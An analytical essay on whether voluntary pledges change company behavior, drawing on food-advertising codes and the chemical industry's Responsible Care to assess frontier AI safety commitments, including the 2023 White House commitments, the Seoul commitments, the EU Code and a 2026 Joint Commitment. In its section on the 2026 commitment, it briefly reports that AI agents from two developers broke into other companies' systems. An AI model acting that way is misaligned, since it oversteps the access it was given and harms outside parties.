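# Do Voluntary Industry Pledges Change Behavior? Evidence from Advertising Codes for Frontier AI Commitments

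## What pledge-based codes are

A pledge-based code is a set of public promises that companies make voluntarily, individually or jointly, about their own conduct. Food manufacturers have promised to stop advertising sugary products to young children. Makers of alcohol, medicines and tobacco have adopted codes on how they promote their products. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can do, and hold back systems whose risks they cannot control. Companies usually make these promises under public pressure, often while legislators are considering regulation. Researchers have long disagreed about how much the promises change what companies do.

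The dispute matters for AI because the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, depends largely on companies' promises. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage these models' risks remained voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements. In September 2026 the United States government again chose promises over rules when six companies signed a joint commitment at the White House.

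The oldest joint AI pledge dates only from July 2023. Advertising codes have a much longer record, and outsiders have been able to measure it because advertisements are public. A researcher can record a week of television, count the commercials for sweets, and compare the count with what the manufacturers promised. Nobody outside an AI company can watch a safety test in the same way. The two fields differ in many respects, above all in the scale of the possible harm, but the advertising studies provide evidence on matters that any voluntary code has to settle, such as who joins, what the wording covers and who checks compliance.

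### Definition and working parts

A pledge-based code binds only the companies that sign it. These signatories can normally withdraw, and if they break the code, they mostly risk embarrassment or a complaint to a trade body. A statute, by contrast, binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A technical standard describes how to do or measure something, such as how to organize a risk assessment or determine the sugar content of a drink. It binds no one unless a company promises to follow it or a legislature requires it.

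Codes with similar wording can have quite different legal standing. *Food Advertisement and Marketing Policies Aimed at Reducing Childhood Obesity* (Khan, Suggs and colleagues, 2024) compares marketing rules across high-income countries, including two English codes that both restrict the use of licensed cartoon characters and promotional offers to sell foods high in fat, salt or sugar to children. It lists the code for posters, print and online media as a self-regulatory guideline and the code for television and radio as a statutory law.

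Older advertising codes mostly govern how an advertisement may look. For example, the Canadian broadcast code that Khan and colleagues describe bars commercials that present a snack as a meal, but a chocolate manufacturer can follow that rule and still advertise chocolate to children. The food pledges that appeared from 2005 onwards govern which foods companies may advertise to children at all. Hawkes and Harris (2011), in *An analysis of the content of food industry pledges on marketing*, identified this as the main break with earlier practice. They also noted that a single company or trade group generally issued the older codes, while a pledge brings together several companies, with some form of trade group acting as secretariat.

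All these arrangements have the same six parts. The first is signing, which is voluntary. The second is the terms, which use definitions to set what signatories have promised, such as who counts as a child or which test result makes a model dangerous. The third is checking, by a trade body, a hired auditor, academics, or in some cases nobody. The fourth is the effect, meaning any change in the conduct that caused the concern. The fifth is revision, in which signatories make the text stricter or looser. The sixth is legal backing. A government may threaten legislation if the promises fail, punish companies for false public statements, or write the promises into law.

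A code can fail in any one of these parts even if the others work well. For example, every signatory may keep a promise that covers very little of the conduct at issue, and a strict, well-checked promise will do little if the largest companies never sign it.

### The food pledges

In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) called on companies to address problems associated with food marketing to children. As Hawkes and Harris recount, the call followed a systematic review in the United Kingdom that found an association between television food advertising and children's food knowledge, preferences and behavior. British authorities drew on the same findings to develop a regulation restricting food advertising to children under 16. A second review, for the US Institute of Medicine, confirmed the British results. The Institute recommended that food companies shift their marketing to children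 away from products high in added sugar, salt and fat, and that Congress legislate if the industry could not reform voluntarily. In 2005 the European Union's health commissioner also told companies to stop advertising directly to children or face legislation.

In the United States, the Council of Better Business Bureaus, a business-funded self-regulatory organization, launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI) in 2006. Each participating company publishes its own pledge stating what it will and will not advertise to children under 12, and the initiative's staff monitor whether the company keeps it. The Canadian Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CAI), which companies announced in 2007, works in much the same way, and the country's advertising self-regulator administers it.

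The EU Pledge, also from 2007, sets a minimum commitment for its members across the European Union, which each company may exceed. It became the model for pledges in developing and transitional countries. In Australia, two initiatives began in 2009: the Responsible Children's Marketing Initiative for food and drink manufacturers, and a separate one for fast-food chains. Members of the fast-food initiative share a single set of nutrition criteria, which limit the sugar, salt, fat and energy in products they may advertise to children. Under most of the other pledges, each company could write its own criteria. The International Food and Beverage Alliance (IFBA), a group of multinational manufacturers, added a worldwide pledge, and eight of its members had published global commitments by the end of 2009.

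Hawkes and Harris counted thirteen such pledges by December 2009, involving fifty-two companies. By April 2011 there were six more, in India, the Gulf States, Mexico, the Philippines, Switzerland and Turkey. Published dates for the same pledge can differ by a year or more because some authors use the date it was announced and others, including Hawkes and Harris, mostly use the date it took effect.

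Most of the pledges have two tiers. A joint text sets the minimum, and each company then publishes an individual commitment that fills in the details and may be stricter. Ten of the thirteen pledges required such individual commitments, and Hawkes and Harris found eighty-two of them, from thirty-three companies. The second tier was sometimes missing: for the pledges in Russia, South Africa and Thailand they could find no company commitments at all, although the joint texts called for them. (The vocabulary can confuse. In the United States the joint text is the "initiative" and the company's own document is the "pledge"; elsewhere the joint text is usually the pledge.)

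### The AI pledges

Trade bodies organized the food pledges, with governments pressing from outside. Governments themselves convened the main joint promises on AI.

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. They include testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reporting of what each system can and cannot do. The administration also announced in the fact sheet that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Soon afterwards, Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out that the companies had not said how test results would affect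 decisions to release a model.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at an international summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, and others had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Those without a published safety framework also agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France. A safety framework sets out how a developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The commitments have the same two-tier design as the food pledges, with a short joint text and a longer document from each company.

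Some frameworks are older than the Seoul text. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its own that December. The typical framework has an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will put stated safeguards in place before release. Anthropic's original policy also contained a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or withhold release if a model reached a stated danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

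The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, falls between a pledge and a law. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act and also apply to non-signatories. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets those duties.

The most recent joint text is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 29, 2026, which President Donald Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the first deadlines fall on December 31, 2026.

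Public alarm preceded this commitment, as it had the food pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a poll from that month in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The legal setting differed. Food companies acted under an explicit threat of legislation, and the Biden administration paired its 2023 announcement with a plan for laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the 2026 text as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continued to oppose. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it.

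### Three questions inside "does it work?"

People who ask whether a pledge works may be asking whether the signatories did what they said (compliance), whether the conduct that caused concern became less common (effect), or whether the pledge caused the decline (additionality). A pledge can do well on one of these and badly on another. Much of the disagreement over voluntary codes comes from answering one question with evidence about another.

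Suppose each child in a country sees 1,000 television commercials for sugary cereals a year, 100 during children's programs and 900 during family films, quiz shows and sport. The cereal companies pledge to stop advertising sugary cereals during children's programs. A year later, an inspector checks 100 of the companies' commercials in children's programs and finds that 98 are for permitted foods. The compliance rate, the share of checked items that meet the pledge's own terms, is 98 percent.

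The effect is much smaller. The promise applied to only 100 of the original 1,000 commercials, so its coverage, the share of the conduct of concern that its terms address, was 10 percent. Even perfect compliance could not have reduced what children saw by more than a tenth. Suppose also that the companies moved most of the withdrawn commercials to family programs, a shift known as displacement, and that children now see 950 a year. Exposure has fallen by 5 percent. The companies can accurately report near-perfect compliance even though children see almost as many commercials as before.

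Additionality is the change beyond what would have happened without the pledge. In a similar neighboring country with no pledge, the figure also fell over the year, from 1,000 to 960, because children there were watching less television. If the first country's figure would have fallen by the same amount without the pledge, the pledge accounts for 10 of the 50 commercials that disappeared. This estimate would be misleading if the neighbor had different viewing habits, or if companies there changed their advertising because they expected a pledge of their own.

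The same three questions apply to an AI developer that promises outside testing before each release. Compliance means that the testers had access to the model in time. An effect would be fewer dangerous models reaching the public, or less harm from those that do. Additionality would require that the company test more than it would have without the pledge, when it would still have had its customers and reputation to consider. Compliance is by far the easiest to observe, since an outsider can at least look for a published report. The harms that worry people most are rare or have not yet happened, so researchers have little to count.

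Legislators sometimes shelve a bill because an industry has promised to behave. The pledge should then be compared with the law they would have passed, rather than with a world in which companies promised nothing and governments did nothing. Ee and O'Brien raised this possibility about the 2023 White House commitments, which they thought could become either a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. Suppose parliament in the invented country had been ready to pass a law that would have cut the number of commercials children see to 700 a year, but dropped it when the cereal companies made their pledge. Children would then see 250 more commercials a year than they would have without the pledge, even though 98 percent of the commercials the inspector checked met its terms.

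## Why companies sign and who stays out

One reason companies make a pledge is that it might prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built an economic model of this motive, usually called forestalling or preemption. A rival explanation is that companies join to gain a good reputation that only members can use. The two explanations differ on how strict a pledge will be and how long it will last.

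### Forestalling a law

In Maxwell and colleagues' model of pollution, companies first decide how far to cut their emissions voluntarily. The public sees the result and decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes money and effort, because people have to inform themselves, find allies and lobby. They will therefore accept voluntary cuts somewhat smaller than a law would require, and companies can cut just enough that a campaign isn't worth the trouble.

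In an invented example, a law would cost a single company 100, and the probability that parliament will pass it is 0.5, so the expected cost is 50. A pledge would lower the probability to 0.3 and the expected cost to 30. The company therefore gains if the pledge costs it less than 20.

A pledge made for this reason will usually be weaker than the law. Matching the law's requirements would cost the company about 100, but even a pledge certain to stop the law would be worth only 50 to it. The company also has no reason to offer more than it needs to. Suppose a lenient pledge costs 5 and lowers the probability of the law to 0.3, while a strict one costs 30 and lowers it to 0.1. The lenient pledge leaves the company 15 better off and the strict one only 10, so it chooses the lenient one.

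Now suppose an election brings in a government that opposes regulation, and the probability of a law falls to 0.1 even without a pledge. A pledge can then save the company at most 10. If keeping its promise costs 15, the company has a reason to withdraw, weaken the pledge's wording or comply less strictly. A renewed threat of regulation has the opposite effect. In 2011, a US government proposal on nutrition criteria pushed food companies to tighten their own.

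Maxwell and colleagues left this kind of backsliding out of their model by assuming that voluntary cuts are binding, for instance because a company has built them into its plant. A manufacturer is unlikely to tear out cleaner equipment after an election, but an advertiser can book different commercials next month and an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework, so their pledges are easier to reverse. Maxwell and colleagues also relied on this assumption for their most favorable result, that under certain conditions the public is better off accepting voluntary cuts than fighting for a law. They reasoned that the public could have fought and chose not to. That reasoning is much weaker if people cannot see what companies are doing, or if companies can break their promises once the campaign has disbanded.

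Companies also have to coordinate, because each can do better by staying out while the others sign. Suppose ten identical companies face the law in the example, each signature lowers the law's probability by 0.02, and the pledge costs each signatory 15. If all ten sign, each has an expected cost of 45, compared with 50 if nobody signs. But a company that stays out while the other nine sign has an expected cost of only 32. Maxwell and colleagues found that this free riding narrows the circumstances in which companies can forestall a law, and that coordination widens them. This is one reason trade associations so often run pledges and some make participation a condition of membership.

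Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. They used membership in environmental groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups, after the researchers adjusted for income, population and the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves more when they feel threatened. But the result concerns emissions and does not show that signing a joint pledge caused any of the reduction.

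### Membership as a reputation

Customers, investors and neighbors cannot easily see how a company runs its factories. Some would reward a responsible company if they could identify one, and a recognized program can help them do so. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) describes such programs as clubs. A member's main obligation is to follow the club's rules, and in return it may use the club's name. Non-members cannot use the name, and one member's use does not leave less for the others.

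On this account, companies have a reason to want strict rules, because a demanding club has a better reputation. But strict rules are expensive to follow and attract fewer members. A small club may go unnoticed, while one that every company joins does little to identify the best companies. The trade-off also appears in government programs. Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* found that the programs offering the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members.

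Potoski and Prakash accept that companies set up some programs to preempt regulation, and that some impose no real obligations. But they argue that preemption cannot explain why environmental groups, which often want stricter rules, have founded their own programs in forestry and fishing. Their earlier *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) examined about 3,700 US facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had joined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Joining improved facilities' compliance with government regulations, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier record. Membership required a substantial commitment, since setting up the management system and having an outsider audit it could cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. However, the study measured compliance with existing laws, which regulators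 were already enforcing.

A good reputation also attracts companies that have not earned it. Poor performers may join so that they are mistaken for better companies, a problem known as adverse selection. Any member may also adopt the rules without following them, which economists call moral hazard. If outsiders cannot tell these companies from the rest, they reward every member alike.

### The Responsible Care test

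Researchers could test these ideas on the chemical industry's Responsible Care program because large US plants must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to the program. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading American trade body, created it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and a disaster at one company's plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the reputation of all the others.

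Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices but did not commit to any particular level of emissions. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 by 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect given its size and branch of the industry.

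Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as the reputation account predicts. Firms that polluted more than others in the same branch were also more likely to belong, as adverse selection would predict. After 1990, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that method could use only the few firms that joined or left after the start. The study is therefore better evidence that the program failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

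The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the period, so comparing members' emissions before and after they joined would have made the program look successful. The industry improved faster after 1990, but the increase came from non-members, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggested that the program may have turned public attention toward the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the program's effect.

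Later researchers had more years of data and other ways to separate the program's effect from existing differences between members and non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the program. This was a large difference, given that pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year.

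The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Accidents also damage the whole industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body.

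King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care needed informed outsiders who could impose sanctions. In 2005 the program began requiring members to get third-party certification, which let researchers test part of that idea. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certifiers can only check a company against the program's requirements, so if those cover management practices and don't limit emissions, a plant can pass without polluting less.

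### Promising what is already under way

Companies can also limit what a pledge requires of them by promising something they have already done. England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the government launched in 2011 with businesses and other organizations, shows how this can happen. Companies chose from a list of pledges that industry had helped draft, covering food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Cécile Knai and colleagues evaluated the program and asked how many of the pledges covered actions already under way.

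The Global Food Research Program's *Industry Self-regulation*, a review sharply critical of voluntary pledges, reports that companies often pledged to do things they were already doing. The clearest example is the pledges on artificial trans fats. A company could declare that it did not use these fats or promise to remove them. Very few companies chose the promise, and those that made the declaration had removed the fats, or begun to, before the program started. An inspector would have found excellent compliance with the declaration, but it led to almost no additional change.

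The wording of a pledge can make additionality impossible to measure. While developing the program's calorie pledge, officials and companies removed baselines and measurable indicators of progress, and added permitted actions that did not affect companies' existing products. In researchers' interviews with participants, improving their reputation and avoiding regulation stood out as motives. These interviews give some support to both theories of why companies sign, and a company with either motive could satisfy it without doing anything new.

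Companies can meet a numerical target without changing their behavior if the figure was already moving in the right direction. Sixteen American food manufacturers pledged to sell 1 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, and they sold 6.4 trillion fewer. According to the Global Food Research Program, the decline was smaller than expected from earlier trends, and much of it probably came from shoppers switching to cheaper store brands after the recession.

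### Who stays out

Companies that stay out of a pledge can undo its effects. Ten years after the American children's food advertising initiative (CFBAI) began, participating companies had modestly reduced their television food advertising to children. The Global Food Research Program reports that increases by non-participants offset these reductions, and children and young teenagers saw food commercials at a higher rate than before. The share of the market a pledge covers at the start is therefore an unreliable guide to what it can achieve, because companies outside it can expand as members cut back.

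Companies that sign pledges are not necessarily more responsible than those that stay out. On popular Canadian children's websites, products from members of the country's food pledge were 2.5 times more likely to count as unhealthy than products from other advertisers. This resembles the finding that dirtier chemical firms joined Responsible Care. But the Canadian result is a single comparison, so it cannot show whether companies with less healthy products were more likely to sign or whether members failed to improve.

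The same few AI developers have signed most of the joint texts. The table shows where eight developers stood on four of these texts. The EU Code entries follow the European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025.

| Developer | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 | Joint Commitment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
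| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Zhipu AI | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Other companies signed some of these texts later. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group, including Nvidia, that September. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen signatories in Seoul. No Chinese developer was on the European list in August 2025, and all six signatories of the 2026 commitment are American.

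Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but objected to other parts, including the copyright provisions. The Act still applies to both companies.

A year later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the first draft of the Joint Commitment. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The resulting text was one page long and set no deadlines.

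So Meta refused to sign a code backed by law, then drafted a pledge that had no law behind it. The forestalling model predicts this, and the Speaker strongly influences which bills the House considers. But the threat of a federal law was weak at the time. Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse, and President Trump opposed legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) fits these conditions better. It suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition rules out stronger measures. Companies facing public alarm and lawsuits could still gain from taking part.

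Zuckerberg described the text as one that "the whole industry could come to". Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both companies had accepted the 2023 commitments and the more demanding EU Code, so a general aversion to safety pledges probably doesn't explain why they stayed out. Stan reported that the first deadlines, which the White House announced in December 2026, applied to the same six companies.

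## How definitions decide what a pledge covers

A food pledge has to define who counts as a child, when a program counts as aimed at children, and which media, selling techniques, and foods it restricts. An advertisement breaks the pledge only if it falls within all of these definitions, so each one can further reduce what the pledge covers.

In a hypothetical country, 60 percent of the advertising for unhealthy food that children see is on television, and food companies' pledge applies only to television. Of those commercials, 30 percent appear in programs that count as children's programs. Half of these are for foods that fail the companies' own nutrition criteria, and the rest are for foods that pass those criteria but would fail a health ministry's. The pledge therefore covers 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 of the advertising, or 9 percent. Extending it to all media would raise coverage to 15 percent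 if the other two shares stayed the same.

Hawkes and Harris compared these definitions most fully in their study of the thirteen pledges in force in 2009. The pledges had similar outlines but differed greatly in detail, even between pledges by the same company.

### Age and audience

Twelve of the thirteen pledges defined a child as someone under 12. The Australian fast-food initiative used 14, so McDonald's and Burger King defined a child differently in Australia than elsewhere. Some companies set even lower limits in their own worldwide guidelines, which were separate from the pledges. Cadbury used 8 and Campbell's Soup used 6. The British government's broadcasting rules protected everyone under 16.

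The effect of an age limit depends on whom an industry advertises to. Soft drink companies pledged to advertise almost none of their drinks to children under 12, but a US government analysis found that 96 percent of their 2007 spending on marketing to young people was aimed at teenagers. Breakfast cereal companies, which market mostly to children under 12, all chose pledges that look less strict because they exempted products meeting the companies' own nutrition criteria.

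Next, a pledge has to say which programs are aimed at children. Most do this with an audience threshold, and the restrictions apply when the share of children in the audience is above it. Ten of the pledges set the threshold at half the audience, and the other three used looser wording such as "majority". Individual companies could choose a lower one, and Mars used 25 percent in all its commitments. Signatories to several pledges later lowered their thresholds.

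A threshold based on children's share of the audience can exempt shows that reach many children. In an invented example, a family show has 2,000,000 viewers, of whom 20 percent (400,000) are children, and a children's program has 200,000 viewers, of whom 60 percent (120,000) are children. A pledge with a 35 percent threshold covers the children's program but exempts the family show, which reaches more than three times as many children. Lowering the threshold to Mars's 25 percent would not change the result for either program.

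Companies have a reason to prefer a percentage, because a ban on sweet commercials during the family show would also stop them from advertising to its 1,600,000 adult viewers, whom they may legitimately want to reach. But the number of children who see a commercial depends as much on the size of the audience as on the percentage who are children. Hawkes and Harris cited American and Australian analyses that found a significant amount of the food advertising children saw on television aired during programs with mostly older viewers.

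Governments have set lower thresholds. Quebec bans advertising to children under 13, and its restrictions apply in full once children make up more than 15 percent of the audience. Below that level, a company may advertise as long as it does not design the commercial to appeal to children. The British rules applied to a program if the proportion of its viewers under 16 was at least 20 percent higher than in the general audience. If under-16s made up 15 percent of all viewers, for instance, the rules would cover programs where they made up at least 18 percent.

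Which shows an audience threshold covers also depends on the age limit. Suppose another 10 percent of the family show's viewers are between 12 and 15. Raising the age limit from 12 to 16 would increase the share of viewers counted as children from 20 to 30 percent, so a pledge with a 25 percent threshold would then cover the show.

### Media and techniques

The pledges mentioned eleven kinds of media in all. Every pledge included television, and most included print, radio, schools and advertising on other companies' websites. The South African pledge covered only television and schools, and few pledges covered cinema, video games or the food companies' own websites. None covered promotions in shops and restaurants, although a few companies included some of these in their individual commitments.

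A pledge may cover a medium but restrict only some of the techniques companies use in it. Six of the pledges restricted only advertising. Others also limited toy offers, celebrities or licensed characters, which are cartoon figures that a food company pays to use. But every pledge exempted packaging and brand characters, the mascots that companies own. A cereal company could therefore agree not to use a film's cartoon hero in its commercials and still put its own cartoon tiger on its boxes.

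These exemptions left out a lot of marketing. Harris and Graff (2011), in *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing*, reported that American food companies spent $106 million in 2006 on packaging, signs and store promotions designed to appeal to children, compared with $514 million on television and other national media. Between 2006 and 2008, as the American initiative was getting under way, the number of supermarket products whose packaging carried promotional tie-ins aimed at young people rose by 78 percent.

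Vague wording can weaken a rule even where it applies. A US self-regulatory guideline required advertisers to focus children's attention on the product and keep any toy offer "clearly secondary". Bernhardt, Wilking and colleagues tested whether advertisers did this in *How Television Fast Food Marketing Aimed at Children Compares with Adult Advertisements* (2013). They took 92 commercials for children's meals that McDonald's and Burger King ran between July 2009 and June 2010 and matched each with a commercial for adults from the same company.

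Toys appeared in 69 percent of the children's commercials and 1 percent of the adult ones. The largest food image typically measured 20 percent of the screen's diagonal in the children's commercials and 45 percent in the adult ones. Yet 78 percent of the children's commercials showed milk or apple slices, so a company could feature a healthy food while giving the toy more attention. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that the companies had not followed the guideline. They measured what was on the screen but did not test what children noticed.

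A perfect compliance rate also means less when a pledge covers little. *Marketing of Food and Beverages to Children in the Eastern Mediterranean Region*, by Al-Jawaldeh and Jabbour (2022), cites an industry monitoring report that found 100 percent compliance with the International Food and Beverage Alliance's pledge in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2020. The pledge applied only to children's programs and did not cover shop promotions or the sponsorship of children's activities. In Lebanon, which had no such pledge, researchers found in 2016 and 2017 that unhealthy products accounted for all the food commercials in children's programs and 85 percent of those in programs for general audiences. Companies there could have fully complied with a pledge on the same terms without changing any of their commercials in general-audience programs.

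Geography can limit coverage too. Burger King did business in about 71 countries, but the pledges it had signed applied in only 16 of them.

### Who writes the nutrition criteria

Most of the commitments exempted foods that met the company's own nutrition criteria, and Hawkes and Harris found twenty-nine different sets of criteria. Some companies did not publish theirs. Sanitarium in Australia and Sadia in Brazil, for example, said they used internal criteria.

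Many of the criteria set limits per serving, and a common one was 12 grams of added sugar. This limit would allow a cereal with a 30-gram serving to be 40 percent sugar. General Mills used servings of 26 to 50 grams for its American cereals, so the limit would allow 46 percent sugar at the smallest serving and 24 percent at the largest. Two companies could therefore adopt the same limit and permit very different products.

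General Mills, Kellogg's and Cereal Partners Worldwide, a joint venture of General Mills and Nestlé, had criteria that let them advertise the vast majority of sugared cereals to children, including some that were more than 40 percent sugar. The criteria did not distinguish plain cereals such as Corn Flakes from sweetened ones such as Frosties and Coco Pops. The only breakfast cereals allowed under the British government's criteria were muesli and wheat biscuits without added sugar.

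Harris and Graff found other sugary products among the "better-for-you" foods that members of the American initiative could advertise to children, including some flavors of toaster pastry and juice drinks that were only 10 percent juice. The juice drinks had 16 grams of sugar in a six-ounce serving, or about 9 grams per 100 milliliters.

Surveys that apply independent criteria to all food advertising suggest how much a lenient standard could let through. In Oman in 2015 and 2016, 71 percent of food advertisements on the television channels popular with children were for products high in fat, sugar or salt. This figure does not show how many of those advertisements met the criteria of the eight multinational companies that had signed a pledge for the Gulf States in 2010. Al-Jawaldeh and Jabbour report that, according to local officials, the companies had not put the pledge into practice in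 Oman, and the survey also counted advertisers that had never signed.

Some company criteria were strict. Twenty-one commitments allowed no exemptions based on nutrition, so their restrictions applied to all or nearly all of the company's products. Mars took this approach in all its commitments until 2010.

### Loopholes and narrow drafting

A company may choose a narrow definition so that it can carry on as before. Drafters may also write one because they copied an existing industry standard or did not foresee what their wording would leave out. Children see the same advertisements in either case, but the reason matters to anyone trying to improve the pledge. Pointing out a gap may be enough to correct an oversight, while a company that wants the gap will defend it or find another.

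Whether companies use a gap in a pledge is some evidence of why they wrote it. The American and Canadian pledges originally let a company apply the restrictions to only half its advertising if the other half carried messages about healthy lifestyles. Most American participants either never chose this option or soon applied the restrictions to all their advertising, and both pledges dropped the option by 2010. If companies had written it to escape the restrictions, more of them would probably have kept using it.

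A close fit between an exemption and a company's products can also suggest that the exemption was deliberate. Kellogg's set a fairly strict sodium limit, but four of its commitments allowed a higher one for a single brand of waffle. Waffles were the only product it advertised to children that exceeded the normal limit, so the exception was probably deliberate, although Kellogg's published it openly. Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy company, set a cheese limit in its Australian commitment that allowed more sodium than most. This case is more ambiguous because cheese is naturally salty, and any workable standard might treat it differently from yogurt.

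When criticized, food companies were apparently more willing to widen their own definitions than to let a government write them. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission asked the American initiative to cover more kinds of marketing, and in 2009 the initiative became the first pledge to include company websites, video games and mobile phones. But the food industry opposed the British government's definitions of age, audience and nutrition, and reportedly resisted an American attempt to set common nutrition criteria.

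Drafting records are the most direct evidence because they can show who proposed a change and why, but they are more often available for laws than for pledges. A California Assembly committee recorded that legislators had narrowed SB 53, a bill on frontier AI, "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. The record shows that the narrowing was deliberate, but not whether the opponents wanted to avoid scrutiny or sincerely thought the bill would burden smaller companies.

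### The wording of AI pledges

AI pledges raise similar problems of scope. Where the 2023 White House commitments referred to particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (quoted in Ee and O'Brien). This left out every model then on the market, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Coverage could grow as companies trained stronger models, but the word "overall" would still exclude a model that was dangerous in one respect and weaker in most others, such as a system trained only for biology.

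Other parts of the text were narrower than the announcement suggested. The White House spoke of helping people know when content was AI-generated, but the detailed commitment covered sound and images and apparently not text. The companies also promised to release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "only when intended". That wording rules out leaks and theft, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing to publish its weights.

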